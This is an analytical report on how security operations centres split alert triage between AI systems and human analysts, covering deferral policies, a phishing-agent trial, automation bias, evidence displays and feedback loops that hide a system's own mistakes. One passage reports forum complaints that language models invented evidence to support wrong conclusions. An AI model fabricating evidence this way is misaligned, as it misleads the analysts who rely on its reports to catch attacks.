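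The preprint studies such a change with four classifiers that were trained on network traffic from one public dataset and tested on a later one. After recalibration with labelled examples from the later dataset, the worst-affected classifiers deferred 79–99% of alerts. Deferring is much safer than continuing to decide as many alerts while errors rise unnoticed. But the hospital would get this protection only after someone had noticed the new attack and labelled enough examples of it.

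### A policy that learns when to defer

Asking an analyst does not always help when the system is unsure, because the analyst may do no better. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) distinguish methods that consider only the model's confidence from learning to defer, which also estimates whether a person would be right. If the model is 70% likely to be right about an alert and the analyst on duty is 60% likely, the model should decide, even though 70% is low.

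The deferral model, which chooses whether the system or the analyst decides, can itself be wrong. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* points out that a poorly fitted deferral model can jeopardise the whole workflow. It proposes applying conformal methods to the deferral decision too, so that cases where this choice is uncertain can be flagged.

Jalalvand and colleagues developed a policy for SOCs that keeps learning from analysts' verdicts. Their system, Learning to Defer with Human Feedback, handles each hour's alerts in four steps:

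1. A prediction model made of four classifiers rates each alert as normal, low, medium, high or critical.
2. Software compares the alert with a repository of alerts that analysts have already checked. If it finds a match, it uses the analyst's priority and skips the remaining steps.
3. For any other alert, a reinforcement-learning agent either accepts the model's priority or defers to an analyst.
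4. The analyst confirms or corrects the priority of each deferred alert. The verdict goes into the repository and determines the agent's reward.

The agent bases its choice on a short list of numbers called the state. Priorities run from 0 for normal to 4 for critical, and 10 means unknown. If the prediction model rates an alert as high, for example, the list starts with 3. One of the alert's features matches only past critical alerts, which adds a 4, while another matches alerts of several priorities, which adds a 10. The alert as a whole is closest to past critical alerts, which adds another 4. The last number is 10 until an analyst sets a priority. From many such lists, the agent can learn that the model has probably rated this alert too low.

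The reward depends on what the analyst finds. Deferring an alert whose priority was already right costs the agent 5 points, and deferring one with a wrong priority earns between 1 and 9 points. Accepting the model's priority always earns zero. If e is the chance that the model is wrong and the alert would then turn out to be critical, deferral has a positive expected reward when

9e − 5(1 − e) > 0

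This simplifies to 14e > 5, so deferral pays when e is above 5/14, or about 36%. The same calculation gives a threshold for each priority:

| Correct priority, if the model is wrong | Reward for deferring | Deferral pays if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 9 | 5/14, or 36% |
| High | 7 | 5/12, or 42% |
| Medium | 5 | 5/10, or 50% |
| Low | 3 | 5/8, or 63% |
| Normal | 1 | 5/6, or 83% |

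These thresholds are based on the simplifying assumption that any error would fall in the class shown. In practice, the agent must decide before the analyst's finding is available. If half the possible errors were critical and half normal, the average reward for deferring a wrong priority would be 5, and the threshold would be 50%. The calculation also treats each decision separately, whereas the agent gives some weight to later rewards.

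The weights express priorities. Correcting a critical alert earns nine times as much as correcting a normal one, and an unnecessary review loses 5 points. With these values, a 30% chance that the model has underrated a critical attack doesn't justify asking an analyst, because the expected reward is 2.7 − 3.5 = −0.8. A hospital would probably want an analyst to review that alert. If it raised the reward for correcting a critical alert from 9 to 95, the threshold for asking would fall to 5%. Jalalvand and colleagues say that users can change the weights and that tuning them was not central to their comparison, so a hospital shouldn't adopt the published values by default.

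The zero for accepting a priority also causes a problem, because the agent gets it even when the priority is wrong. If the agent accepts the model's normal rating for the theft of scans, it gets the same zero as when it correctly accepts a normal rating for a harmless printer alert. No analyst has checked either alert, so the system has no verdict to base a penalty on. The agent can learn that it should have deferred an alert only by deferring similar ones. To gain this experience, it makes some choices at random, starting at about 75% and falling to about 7% by the end of the 12-week test.

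### What the test found and left out

Jalalvand and colleagues simulated 12 weeks of work for one analyst, with an average of 400 alerts an hour. The analyst had 48 minutes of each hour for reviews, which took from one minute for a normal alert to 4.5 minutes for a critical one. The alerts came from two public datasets of network traffic, UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017.

| Critical alerts | UNSW-NB15 | CICIDS2017 |
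|---|---|---|
| Correct priority, prediction model alone | 84.1% | 62.4% |
| Correct priority among alerts processed by the voting threshold | 86.4% | 60.0% |
| Correct priority among alerts processed by the learned policy | 97.7% | 100% |
| Share of critical alerts that the learned policy processed | 99.7% | 63% |

On UNSW-NB15, the policy processed nearly every critical alert and corrected most of the prediction model's mistakes. Its deferrals fell from 16 an hour early in the test to 10 near the end. The prediction model had rated every normal alert correctly, so the researchers kept normal alerts out of the deferral step. This saved a great deal of time, but a working SOC could rarely be so sure of its model.

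On CICIDS2017, the perfect score covers only 348 of the 553 critical alerts. The analyst's time ran out before the policy processed the other 205 (37%), so those alerts kept the priority the model had given them. Jalalvand and colleagues assume the model's average accuracy of 62.4% for those 205, which would make overall accuracy about 86%.

The true figure may be much lower, because the system processes alerts in order of the model's priorities. In one comparison, the model gave 21 critical alerts the wrong priority and rated all of them as normal, which would put them at the back of the queue. At its average accuracy, the model would get about 208 of the 553 critical alerts wrong, close to the 205 that the policy never processed. If these were mostly the same alerts, the policy hardly improved overall accuracy on critical alerts.

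The simulated analyst never made a mistake because it took every verdict from the dataset's correct labels. Real analysts make mistakes, and the repository has no way to revise a wrong verdict once it is stored. The researchers also didn't retrain the prediction model during the 12 weeks, which let them study deferral under stable conditions but left out the changes that a SOC most needs to handle. Both datasets are old benchmarks and may not resemble current attacks.

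Like Rieger and colleagues, the researchers used severity ratings as the correct priorities. They also removed the computers' addresses, so the system couldn't distinguish alerts about the patient-record server from alerts about the test server.

### When analysts run out of time

Most deferral methods consider one case at a time. If the hospital's best analyst is more accurate than the software and every other analyst, such a method would send that analyst every alert. Alves and colleagues instead limit how many cases each person can take in a batch, such as one day's alerts, and look for the best assignment across the whole batch.

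Suppose two alerts arrive and the analyst has time for one:

| | Chance that the model is right | Chance that the analyst is right |
|---|---|---|
| Alert A | 60% | 95% |
| Alert B | 90% | 97% |

The analyst would do better than the system on both A and B, and is most likely to be right about B. But sending A to the analyst gives an expected 1.85 correct decisions (0.95 + 0.90), while sending B gives 1.57 (0.60 + 0.97). The analyst should review the case where doing so improves the decision most. If mistakes on B do far more harm than mistakes on A, the hospital should weight the improvements by that harm, which could reverse the choice.

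Alves and colleagues tested their method on bank fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, so its value in a SOC is uncertain. The method reduced the average cost of errors by 8.4% and did significantly better than other methods in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, it was no better than assigning alerts at random. Managers can change the limits without retraining anything, for example when two analysts are ill.

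*Human-in-the-loop Cyber Intrusion Detection Using Active Learning*, by Kim, Dán and Zhu, accounts for both analysts' limited time and their mistakes. The system can send the same alert for investigation more than once, and it gives less weight to verdicts when analysts are more error-prone. In simulations, choosing the most informative alerts reduced the time to detect an attack by up to 79% compared with fixed priorities. The model of analysts is more realistic than in the test by Jalalvand and colleagues, but the system still needs a good estimate of how often analysts are wrong.

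However well alerts are assigned, analysts have time to review only a limited number. Suppose the hospital's system normally defers 250 alerts a day, within the analysts' capacity of 288. Then attackers start using the scan viewer, and the system becomes uncertain about 4,000 alerts that it would normally have closed. Analysts now have 4,250 deferred alerts and can review less than 7% of them that day. The results in the dual-threshold preprint suggest that the backlog could be even larger. If the system deferred 79% of the hospital's alerts, it would defer almost 8,000 in a single day, which would take analysts nearly 28 days to review.

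The hospital then has to decide what happens to alerts that nobody can review. If they stay open, attackers have more time. If the system's own verdict stands, the hospital accepts the decisions that deferral was supposed to avoid. An error limit calibrated for alerts below the closing threshold doesn't cover those decisions. If the system isolates every computer involved, doctors may lose access to scans during the morning's clinics.

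Learning to Defer with Human Feedback doesn't solve this problem, because its state doesn't include the length of the queue. The penalty for an unnecessary review is 5 points whether ten alerts are waiting or 4,000. A system can also be at its weakest when it has to take over from busy analysts, because some methods train the classifier to concentrate on the cases it will keep, which makes it worse at those it would normally defer. To avoid this, Alves and colleagues train the classifier separately from the deferral model.

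Sensible defaults would differ by machine. The hospital could let the system isolate ordinary laptops, keep alerts about the scan archive open, and call in a clinical engineer for the pumps. Managers and clinical staff should agree on these defaults in advance, because the software will apply its existing settings during an attack.

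## What analysts are shown and how they act on it

When the system defers a case to an analyst, the analyst's decision depends partly on what the system displays. If the hospital's system has already labelled an email as safe, an analyst may read it less carefully. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Because of this bias, the software can still make most of the hospital's decisions in practice, even if a person approves every verdict.

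### Six things a system can show

Suppose a hospital clerk reports an email that claims to come from the supplier of the scan viewer and asks staff to log in through a link. An agent examines the email before an analyst opens it. The system can then show the analyst any of these:

| What the system shows | Example | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | The email is third in the queue | What to open next |
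| Verdict | Malicious | Whether to escalate or close the case |
| Confidence value | 85% likely to be malicious | Whether to check further before acting |
| Explanation | The link imitates the supplier's address | Whether the system's reasoning makes sense |
| Underlying evidence | The email, the link's real address and a log of who clicked | Whether the verdict is right and which accounts to contain |
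| Notice of model change | Last night's update changed how the agent treats supplier emails | How far to rely on experience with earlier verdicts |

A ranking of alerts influences which ones analysts read first, and they can't correct the ranking of alerts they never reach. A verdict gives analysts a conclusion they are supposed to reach themselves. A confidence value helps only if analysts know how high it must be for them to rely on it, which depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

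An explanation is easy to mistake for evidence. When the university agent misclassified a request for an ordinary image as an SQL injection, its explanation sounded sensible, and the mistake was visible only in the request itself.

### Microsoft's trial of a phishing agent

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested how analysts work with a Microsoft agent that sorts suspicious emails reported by employees. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, but the 167 analysts who took part came from outside the company.

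The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of them malicious, and the agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to plant mistakes to see how analysts handle them. To create a missed attack, Bono relabelled a malicious email as safe and attached a plausible explanation, such as one the agent had written for a similar but legitimate message. To create a false alarm, Bono did the reverse, relabelling a safe email as malicious.

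Each analyst classified 25 emails. The agent's verdict was correct for 19 harmless emails and four malicious ones. The other two were planted errors, one malicious email labelled safe and one harmless email labelled malicious. Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups:

- The 52 controls received the emails in random order and saw nothing from the agent.
- The 59 "blind" analysts received the five emails labelled malicious first, but didn't know that an agent had ordered the queue and saw no verdicts.
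- The 56 "aware" analysts received the same order and saw the agent's verdicts and explanations. Bono told them that about 80% of its malicious verdicts and 95% of its safe verdicts were correct.

Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and a correct answer earned four points for a malicious email and one for a harmless email.

Microsoft's product closes the emails it judges safe, so analysts never see them. In the trial, however, everyone reviewed all 25. Bono calculated the effect of hiding the safe emails by combining the analysts' answers on flagged emails with the agent's own verdicts on the rest. The main measure was the number of malicious emails that analysts correctly identified per minute. For aware analysts who read only flagged emails, it is

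(agent's precision × share of malicious flagged emails that analysts confirm) / average minutes per flagged email

The gain over the controls depended on how common malicious email was and how accurate the agent was:

| Share of emails that are malicious | Agent's precision and recall | Malicious emails found per minute, compared with controls | Share of gain from prioritising the queue and hiding safe emails |
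|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 100% | 6.5 times | 83% |
| 12% | 80% | 5.0 times | 78% |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times | 87% |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times | 83% |

The rest of the gain came from seeing the verdicts and explanations. The bottom row's 80% accuracy is close to what Microsoft measures on its own large samples, although Bono calls that row pessimistic. The perfect score is based on only 11 malicious emails, and an agent that missed one in five would still catch all 11 about 9% of the time. If 12% of reported emails are malicious, as in Microsoft's sample, the fivefold gain is probably the most realistic.

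Much of the gain comes from analysts reading fewer harmless emails. About one in eight reported emails is malicious, compared with nearly all of those flagged by an accurate agent. The formula uses the agent's precision but not its recall. The number of malicious emails found per minute could therefore stay the same even if the agent missed half of them, because analysts would spend no time on the missed ones.

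Recall therefore needs a separate check. The control group caught 79% of malicious emails. With safe emails hidden, aware analysts would have caught 88% if the agent was perfect and 70% if it was 80% accurate. Adjusting for analysts' experience reduced the drop in the second case to four percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Precision rose from 42% to at least 88% in both cases, so analysts would raise far fewer false alarms.

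### How analysts handled the planted errors

The next table compares analysts who saw the verdicts with controls who judged the same kinds of email without them.

| Email and agent's verdict | Result | Aware analysts | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, labelled malicious | Analyst was right | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, labelled safe | Analyst was right | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, labelled malicious | Analyst was wrong | 54% | 48% |
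| Malicious, labelled safe | Analyst was wrong | 46% | 17% |

Aware analysts spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the controls did. The table of times appears to mix units, so only the relative difference is usable. Bono concludes that the aware analysts did not accept the agent's verdicts of "malicious" without checking them. That may be right, but each analyst saw only one harmless email labelled malicious. With groups this small, the six-point difference is compatible with a true effect of up to about 25 points.

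Wrong "safe" verdicts had a much clearer effect. Based on the percentages, about 26 of the 56 aware analysts accepted the planted "safe" verdict, while 9 of the 52 controls misjudged the same kind of email.

The verdict may not explain all of that difference. Aware analysts always saw the malicious email labelled safe after the first five emails, among 19 harmless ones, while controls could see it anywhere in the queue. A long run of harmless emails might make anyone less careful, even without a verdict. Bono's comparison leaves out the blind group, which saw emails in the same order as the aware analysts but without verdicts, and whose results would help separate the two causes.

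The planted errors may also have been easier to spot than real ones. The agent had originally classified these emails correctly, and the emails it actually misses may be harder for people too. In that case, unaided analysts would miss more than 17% of them.

### Hiding safe emails or changing the review

Bono treats the result as support for hiding the emails that the agent calls safe, since analysts mostly agree with the agent about them anyway and could better spend their time elsewhere. But the same result could mean that people are a weak check when they already know the verdict. In that case, the hospital would have a reason to keep analysts reviewing these emails but change how they do it.

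The trial's figures allow a rough test of both arguments. Suppose hospital staff report 500 emails, of which 100 are malicious, the same proportion as in the trial. The agent flags 80 of the malicious emails and calls the other 20 safe. It also flags 20 harmless emails and calls the other 380 safe. Analysts read all 100 flagged emails with the verdict shown, and the hospital has to decide what to do with the 400 that the agent calls safe.

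| Treatment of the 400 emails called safe | Emails analysts read | Malicious emails caught, out of 100 | False alarms among the 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide them | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Review them with the verdict shown | 500 | 81 | 53 |
| Review them without the verdict | 500 | 87 | 133 |

Reviewing these emails makes a meaningful difference. Even analysts who saw the agent's wrong verdict caught about half of its misses, which here means 11 more malicious emails. Catching each one takes about 37 reviews and comes with five false alarms. At $15 a review, that is about $555 per malicious email caught.

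The hospital's analysts are short of time, though, and the last alert they reach in a day has an expected loss of $300. If they spent 37 reviews on emails the agent called safe, they would miss other alerts with a total expected loss of at least $11,100. The hospital earlier put the loss from a missed malicious email at $20,000, so it should still review these emails. If it had put the loss at $5,000, hiding them would be better. Microsoft's default can therefore suit one customer and not another, even if the agent is equally accurate for both.

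The argument that people are a weak check after they see a verdict is stronger, but hiding the verdict would increase false alarms. Analysts would catch six more malicious emails and raise 80 more false alarms, or about 14 for each extra email caught. In the trial, safe verdicts made analysts less suspicious of both malicious and harmless emails. Showing those verdicts was worthwhile under the trial's scoring, which counted a malicious email only four times as much as a harmless one, but it would be a bad choice for the hospital if a false alarm costs $50 and a missed email $20,000.

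The bottom row also assumes that analysts would judge these emails as the controls did. If the hospital put all 400 in a separate queue, analysts would know what the agent had decided, so the hospital would have to mix in some flagged emails. The figures depend on the trial's proportions. With a better agent or fewer malicious emails, analysts would have to review more emails to find each miss.

Nobody in the trial worked with the safe emails hidden. A more direct experiment would randomly assign analysts to the three treatments in the table and count the malicious emails that got through under each. The hospital could run a small version using old emails whose verdicts it knows.

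### Confidence values and confident wording

A confidence value could reduce automation bias by showing analysts which verdicts to doubt. But the number alone can mislead, because a chance of attack that is low enough to ignore on a test server may be far too high on a patient-record server.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* proposes showing a calibrated confidence value together with a recommendation based on the cost of mistakes. Escalation is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is at least

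cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for escalating an alert is an attack probability of 1/11, or 9.1%. In the January 2026 paper's test on a public traffic dataset, simulated analysts use a threshold of 50% when they see only a verdict, 70% when they see an uncalibrated confidence value, and 9.1% when they see the proposed display. With one of the two classifiers, replacing the verdict alone with the proposed display reduced missed attacks from 27,400 to 77 but raised false alarms from 12,034 to 18,007.

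No people took part, so the result follows largely from the thresholds that the researchers assigned. A real analyst might ignore the recommendation, especially late in a shift with hundreds of alerts waiting. The display also includes a warning that makes the simulated analyst escalate highly uncertain alerts, those between 45% and 55%, but this can't have changed anything because the simulated analyst already escalates everything above 9.1%. The paper describes a study with 40 participants that would compare the displays but gives no results from it.

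Language models also convey confidence through their wording. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), Tariq, Singh and colleagues asked 58 people who were not professional analysts to detect attacks alone and with a language model's help. Of these, 34 judged emails with Llama 2, a small model from 2023, and 24 judged network traffic with GPT-4.

Almost all of the model's replies about emails pointed to specific parts of the message, but only 49% gave a definite verdict. The odds that participants followed the advice were almost five times higher when the wording was definite, and definite wording swayed them even when the model was wrong. The reasons given were little protection, since a reply can cite a link and a sender's address and still reach the wrong conclusion.

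The advice still did more good than harm. Across both tasks, participants corrected 28 wrong answers after correct advice and abandoned eight right answers after wrong advice. They also kept 14 wrong answers despite correct advice. Only 9% of the model's replies about emails and 13% of those about network traffic were wrong, so participants had far fewer chances to be misled than to ignore good advice. The counts therefore don't show whether people are more inclined to trust a model too much or too little.

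### What analysts ask a model for

In experiments like these, researchers usually decide what kind of help participants get. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines what analysts ask for when they can choose. It is the ten-month field study in Ndichu and colleagues' survey, and it covers 3,090 GPT-4 queries from 45 analysts at the security company eSentire. Most of the study's researchers came from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and the last queries date from March 2024.

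About 31% of the queries concerned computer commands, typically asking what a command found during an investigation would do. Another 22% asked for help with writing, such as making an incident description clearer, and 11% concerned code. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts mostly wanted help with interpretation and kept the decision for themselves. They recommend that tools show evidence by default and leave out verdicts.

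The finding fits the conversations, but analysts may have had other reasons for rarely asking for verdicts. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's systems or the internet, and company rules kept analysts from giving it confidential information. It was a poor source of verdicts because it lacked the details of the case. Analysts today might well ask more of an agent that can search the logs.

When analysts asked what a command did, the model often inferred its purpose and pointed out suspicious behaviour. These explanations can also imply a verdict, since an analyst who reads that a command "tries to steal passwords" has little need to ask whether it is malicious. The study did not record the analysts' decisions or whether they were right, so it can't show how much the model influenced them.

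Usage was also uneven among the analysts, who were volunteers. One sent about 600 queries, and 34 used the model only occasionally. Although the study covered only one company and an older model, it is still the best record in this report of what analysts do in their own work.

*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 posts by practitioners about language models on three Reddit security forums, dating from December 2022 to September 2025. Comments were mostly positive about the tools' capabilities and speed, but mostly negative about their reliability, autonomy, security and cost. Only five posts described handing whole classes of routine alerts to fully automatic systems.

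A tool can save or waste time depending on how much checking it needs. One senior analyst reported that average triage time fell from about 45 minutes to less than two. Another poster's team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting its new system as handling incidents. Practitioners who already used language models mentioned scripts and reports more often than triage, perhaps because an analyst can run a script or reread a report to see whether it is right.

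Some posters complained that models invented evidence to support a wrong conclusion. A quotation from a log is therefore reliable only if the software copies it directly from the log and links to the original entry. Even then, an attacker may have written misleading text in that entry.

The forum study has limits too, because Nath and colleagues couldn't verify anyone's job and Reddit users may be keener on new technology than most practitioners. Nath and colleagues also raise a longer-term problem that doesn't depend on how representative the posters are. Many practitioners expect language models to take over entry-level triage, but analysts learn to recognise bad verdicts by doing that work. If the hospital's new analysts only approve the agent's work, the hospital may eventually have nobody who can check it properly.

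### Selecting the evidence

Showing all the evidence doesn't necessarily help, because an analyst may not know which parts matter. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that learns from past investigations which information analysts consulted for different kinds of alert. For a new alert, it suggests what to look at, such as the size of the data packets or the timing of the connection, but doesn't recommend a verdict.

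The assistant learned from simulated analysts, because the researchers had no suitable records from real ones. They then tested it on 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. Each person classified four alerts under each of three conditions:

| Information available | Correct answers | Average time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 65.4% | 187 seconds |
| Only what ContextBuddy selected | 86.5% | 142 seconds |
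| ContextBuddy's selection, with the option to see everything | 65.4% | 183 seconds |

With the selection alone, participants gave 45 correct answers out of 52, compared with 34 when they saw everything. Most of the improvement came from alerts in which harmless traffic resembled an attack. None of the 13 participants recognised it as harmless with all the information, and seven did with the selection. Results for the other three kinds of alert improved by one or two answers each.

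When participants could switch between the selection and the full information, the improvement disappeared. On hard alerts, the two views could point to different conclusions, and participants had trouble deciding which to believe. But this condition always came last in a session of up to two hours, so tiredness may have contributed. Experienced analysts might also make much better use of the full information.

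The participants were more accurate with the selected information than with all of it, but they reported slightly less trust in the explanations. This is a reason to measure analysts' decisions directly instead of asking how much they trust a tool.

These results suggest that a good selection of evidence can help beginners, but they don't show that hiding the rest from professionals is safe. An assistant trained on past investigations may point analysts towards the evidence that mattered in earlier attacks. It might select the hour and size of a transfer from the scan archive, because those revealed the last theft. But once the new viewer makes large night-time transfers normal, the useful evidence is the IT department's change record, which analysts had never needed before. The hospital could put the selected evidence first and keep everything else one click away. ContextBuddy's weakest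 results came from a similar arrangement, so the hospital should test this with its own analysts.

### Judging before seeing the verdict

Another remedy is to make the analyst reach a judgement before the system reveals its own. At the hospital, this could work as follows:

1. The system shows the alert and its evidence, without a verdict or confidence value.
2. The analyst records a provisional verdict and a short reason.
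3. The system reveals its verdict, with the evidence for and against an attack.
4. The analyst keeps or changes the provisional verdict, and a second analyst looks at important cases where the person and the system still disagree.

This gives the hospital two fairly independent assessments. It also produces a record of how often analysts change their minds after seeing the system's verdict and whether those changes were right. The order of the queue can still reveal the system's threat estimates, so the hospital should mix alerts with high and low estimates during these reviews.

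In their ContextBuddy study, Singh and colleagues cite research in which delaying a machine's recommendation reduced over-reliance on it. The delay could also lead analysts, particularly experienced ones, to distrust the machine and dismiss correct advice. The procedure also takes extra time, so it would make sense for alerts on the patient-record server, where a miss costs $200,000, but probably not for every printer alert.

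A system can also present the evidence for and against an attack without giving a verdict. For the billing clerk's login, it might list the missing door-badge entry and the unfamiliar computer as evidence of an attack, and the fact that billing staff sometimes work late at the end of the month as evidence against one. The analyst then has to weigh the two sides, which makes it harder to skip reading the evidence.

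ContextBuddy presented its evidence this way in all three conditions, so the experiment can't show whether this works better than a verdict. Bono's figures suggest that withholding verdicts would probably lead to more false alarms. The control group wrongly called 35% of ordinary harmless emails malicious, compared with 14% for analysts who saw a correct safe verdict. The hospital might therefore keep verdicts for routine emails and withhold them where a missed attack would do the most damage.

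The hospital could test whether any of this helps by occasionally planting a few known attacks falsely marked as safe, much as Bono did, and counting how many its analysts catch. It should tell analysts in advance that it sometimes does this, and exclude the planted verdicts from the data the system learns from.

### Telling analysts that the model has changed

Analysts gradually learn when they can rely on a system. They may notice that it handles newsletters well but often misjudges messages from suppliers. An update can suddenly invalidate what they have learned, even if the display looks the same.

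Suppose the hospital's analysts know that 95% of the agent's safe verdicts are correct, as the aware analysts in Bono's trial were told. If an update lowers this to 90%, the share of malicious emails among those called safe doubles from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10. Analysts who haven't heard about the change will probably keep skimming these emails. If an update instead makes the verdicts more accurate, analysts may keep rechecking ones that no longer need it.

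A useful notice of a model update would include when the change took effect, which kinds of alert it affects, and how the old and new versions classified the same past cases. A notice that reads only "model updated" gives analysts nothing to act on. For example, the hospital could report that the new version classified 18 of 500 old emails differently, correcting 15 mistakes but missing three malicious supplier emails that the old version had caught. Analysts would then know to check supplier emails more carefully.

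Changes to an agent's instructions or stored corrections also need notices, because they can affect verdicts as much as retraining does. But some systems change many times a day, and analysts would soon ignore a message about every change. The hospital could send a notice only when a change alters more than a set number of verdicts on its test cases, or any verdict about an infusion pump. The system should also record which version produced each verdict, so an analyst who reopens an old case knows whether the current version would give the same verdict.

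There is very little evidence about how analysts respond to such notices. In the eSentire study, one analyst repeatedly asked GPT-4 which version it was and then stopped using it. Singh and colleagues suggest that the analyst may have wanted more transparency about the model. One person's behaviour can't establish that, but the hospital could show analysts which version they are using by displaying the version number and the date of the last change beside each verdict.

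## When the system's feedback hides its own mistakes

Analysts can correct a system only on the alerts they see. If the hospital's system closes a real attack as harmless, nobody investigates it or records the mistake. Researchers call such data selective labels, because earlier decisions determine which cases get labeled. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. A court can find out whether a defendant it released came back for trial, but not whether a defendant it kept in jail would have done so. Medicine has a similar problem called verification bias. As *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains, estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if only selected patients get a more definitive test to check the result.

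The hospital is in a better position than the court because an analyst could still find the correct verdict on a closed alert. However, it is hard to know which closed alerts to reopen.

### From a closed alert to a more confident mistake

Suppose the system closes 9,500 of the hospital's 10,098 daily alerts, including 20 of the 99 real ones. Reading the other 598 would take about 13 analysts instead of the current six, so assume the hospital has hired enough and that they judge every alert correctly.

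| | Real attacks | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown to analysts | 79 | 519 | 598 |
| Closed automatically | 20 | 9,480 | 9,500 |
| Total | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |

The system catches 80% of attacks, but it seems to catch all of them because the hospital's records contain 79 confirmed attacks and no missed ones. The records would look the same if the closed alerts contained no attacks.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) states the condition formally. If f(x) is the model's score for a case and τ is the threshold, people learn the true label y only when

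f(x) ≥ τ

Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to underrepresented cases. This can't help with a kind of alert that always scores below τ, because the sample contains no alerts of that kind. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that such corrections often fail in this situation even when the data include everything that influenced the original decisions.

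Retraining can then make the mistake worse. Suppose thieves are copying scans through the hospital's new viewer:

1. The detector gives their alerts a 0.4% chance of being real, and the system closes everything below 0.5%.
2. No analyst sees the alerts, so the case records contain no verdict of "malicious" for them.
3. The hospital's software records every closed alert as benign, and engineers retrain the detector on those records.
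4. The new version rates the same activity at 0.05%. It also lowers its estimate for slightly odder viewer alerts from 0.8% to 0.3%, so the system now closes some attacks that analysts used to catch.

After a month, the training data would contain 600 attacks labelled benign and 2,370 labelled malicious. Only 0.2% of the labels would be wrong, but they would cover a fifth of the attacks. If the engineers left closed alerts out of the training data, they would not teach the detector these false labels, but they still wouldn't learn about the 20 missed attacks.

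Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, simulated this kind of loop with intensive care records. They trained a model on records from 1996 to 1998 to predict which patients would die within 48 hours, then updated it every year until 2019, relabeling its false alarms as deaths before each update. The model became worse at predicting the true outcomes, although its performance can look stable or even improve when measured against the corrupted labels. The researchers assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm corrupts a label, and they expect the same results if missed cases corrupt the labels instead.

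One of their comparisons is useful for a SOC. A model with a 20% false alarm rate, where people corrected a random half of the errors, deteriorated much less than a model with a 10% rate and no corrections, even though about the same number of wrong labels entered the first update in both cases. A stricter threshold removes only the errors close to it, while random correction also reaches errors the model is confident about. Adam and colleagues also warn that a silent trial, in which a model runs without anyone seeing its predictions, can't reveal the problem, because the predictions don't affect the labels.

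### Evidence from security and similar fields

The best field evidence in security comes from Sophos, whose triage system learns from analysts' decisions. From about 1.2 million alerts, Turcotte and colleagues removed the 728,834 that the system itself had closed, leaving 474,034 for training. Sophos also samples alerts that the system would have closed to measure how many it misses, and these samples supply new labels. The precautions are sensible, but Sophos did not compare the system with one that lacked them, so nobody knows how much damage they prevented.

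Most other evidence comes from similar problems outside security. Insurers usually investigate only the claims that look most fraudulent, so they never learn whether the others were fraudulent too. Simulations in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) suggest that an insurer following this policy may never learn which features indicate fraud, however many claims it investigates. Choosing claims at random, with probability proportional to their estimated chance of fraud, appeared to solve the problem. Under this method, the insurer still occasionally investigates claims that look honest.

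Research on card fraud suggests the opposite. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) cites an experiment on card transactions in which investigating the likeliest frauds taught the model most. According to *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), only about 0.2% of transactions in its data were fraudulent, and choosing every case at random would be impractical in a working system. These findings are compatible with the insurance simulations. When attacks are rare, nearly every randomly chosen case is benign and teaches the model little, but a system that never checks random cases can miss a new kind of attack indefinitely. Cardholders also dispute charges they don't recognise, so a bank eventually hears about many frauds that its model missed, whereas patients whose scans have been copied usually have no way of noticing.

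A SOC's own active learning may not fill the gap. *PACT* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that asks analysts to label alerts that score high or near the threshold. Like SEED, it would skip an attack that the detector confidently rates as harmless.

A language-model agent also can't reliably supply the missing verdict by checking its own work. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tested five ways of organising an agent on 1,247 alerts, and each missed at least 40% of the attacks. One design that reviewed its own decisions corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct decisions into errors. Agents often closed alerts because their searches returned no records, although they might have searched in the wrong place. A new design, with a separate agent to challenge each decision and another to judge the dispute, missed only 3.1% of attacks and sent 18.4% of all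 alerts to analysts. That result is less impressive than it looks, because escalating every alert from just two rules would have caught 220 of the 225 attack alerts in this sample with no false alarms.

### Labels that only appear independent

Some mistakes survive even when an analyst sees the alert. Automation bias can lead the analyst to accept a wrong verdict, which the system then stores as human confirmation. The hospital's agent labeled 20 malicious emails safe. At the rates in Microsoft's trial, analysts who saw that verdict would judge about nine of them safe, compared with about three for analysts who didn't see it. If its analysts saw the verdicts, the hospital would know of 11 missed emails instead of 20. Even if analysts judged all 80 flagged malicious emails correctly, the agent would appear to catch 88% of malicious email (80 of 91) when it really catches 80%. Retraining would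 also treat the nine accepted emails as benign examples approved by an analyst.

Sophos's system may contain a milder version of this loop. It shows analysts a threat score from 0 to 10 and the main reasons for it, such as how often analysts investigated similar alerts. The score may influence their decisions, which later feed into new scores. Removing automatic closures from the training data doesn't prevent this, because the decisions people made, which the score may have influenced, remain in the data.

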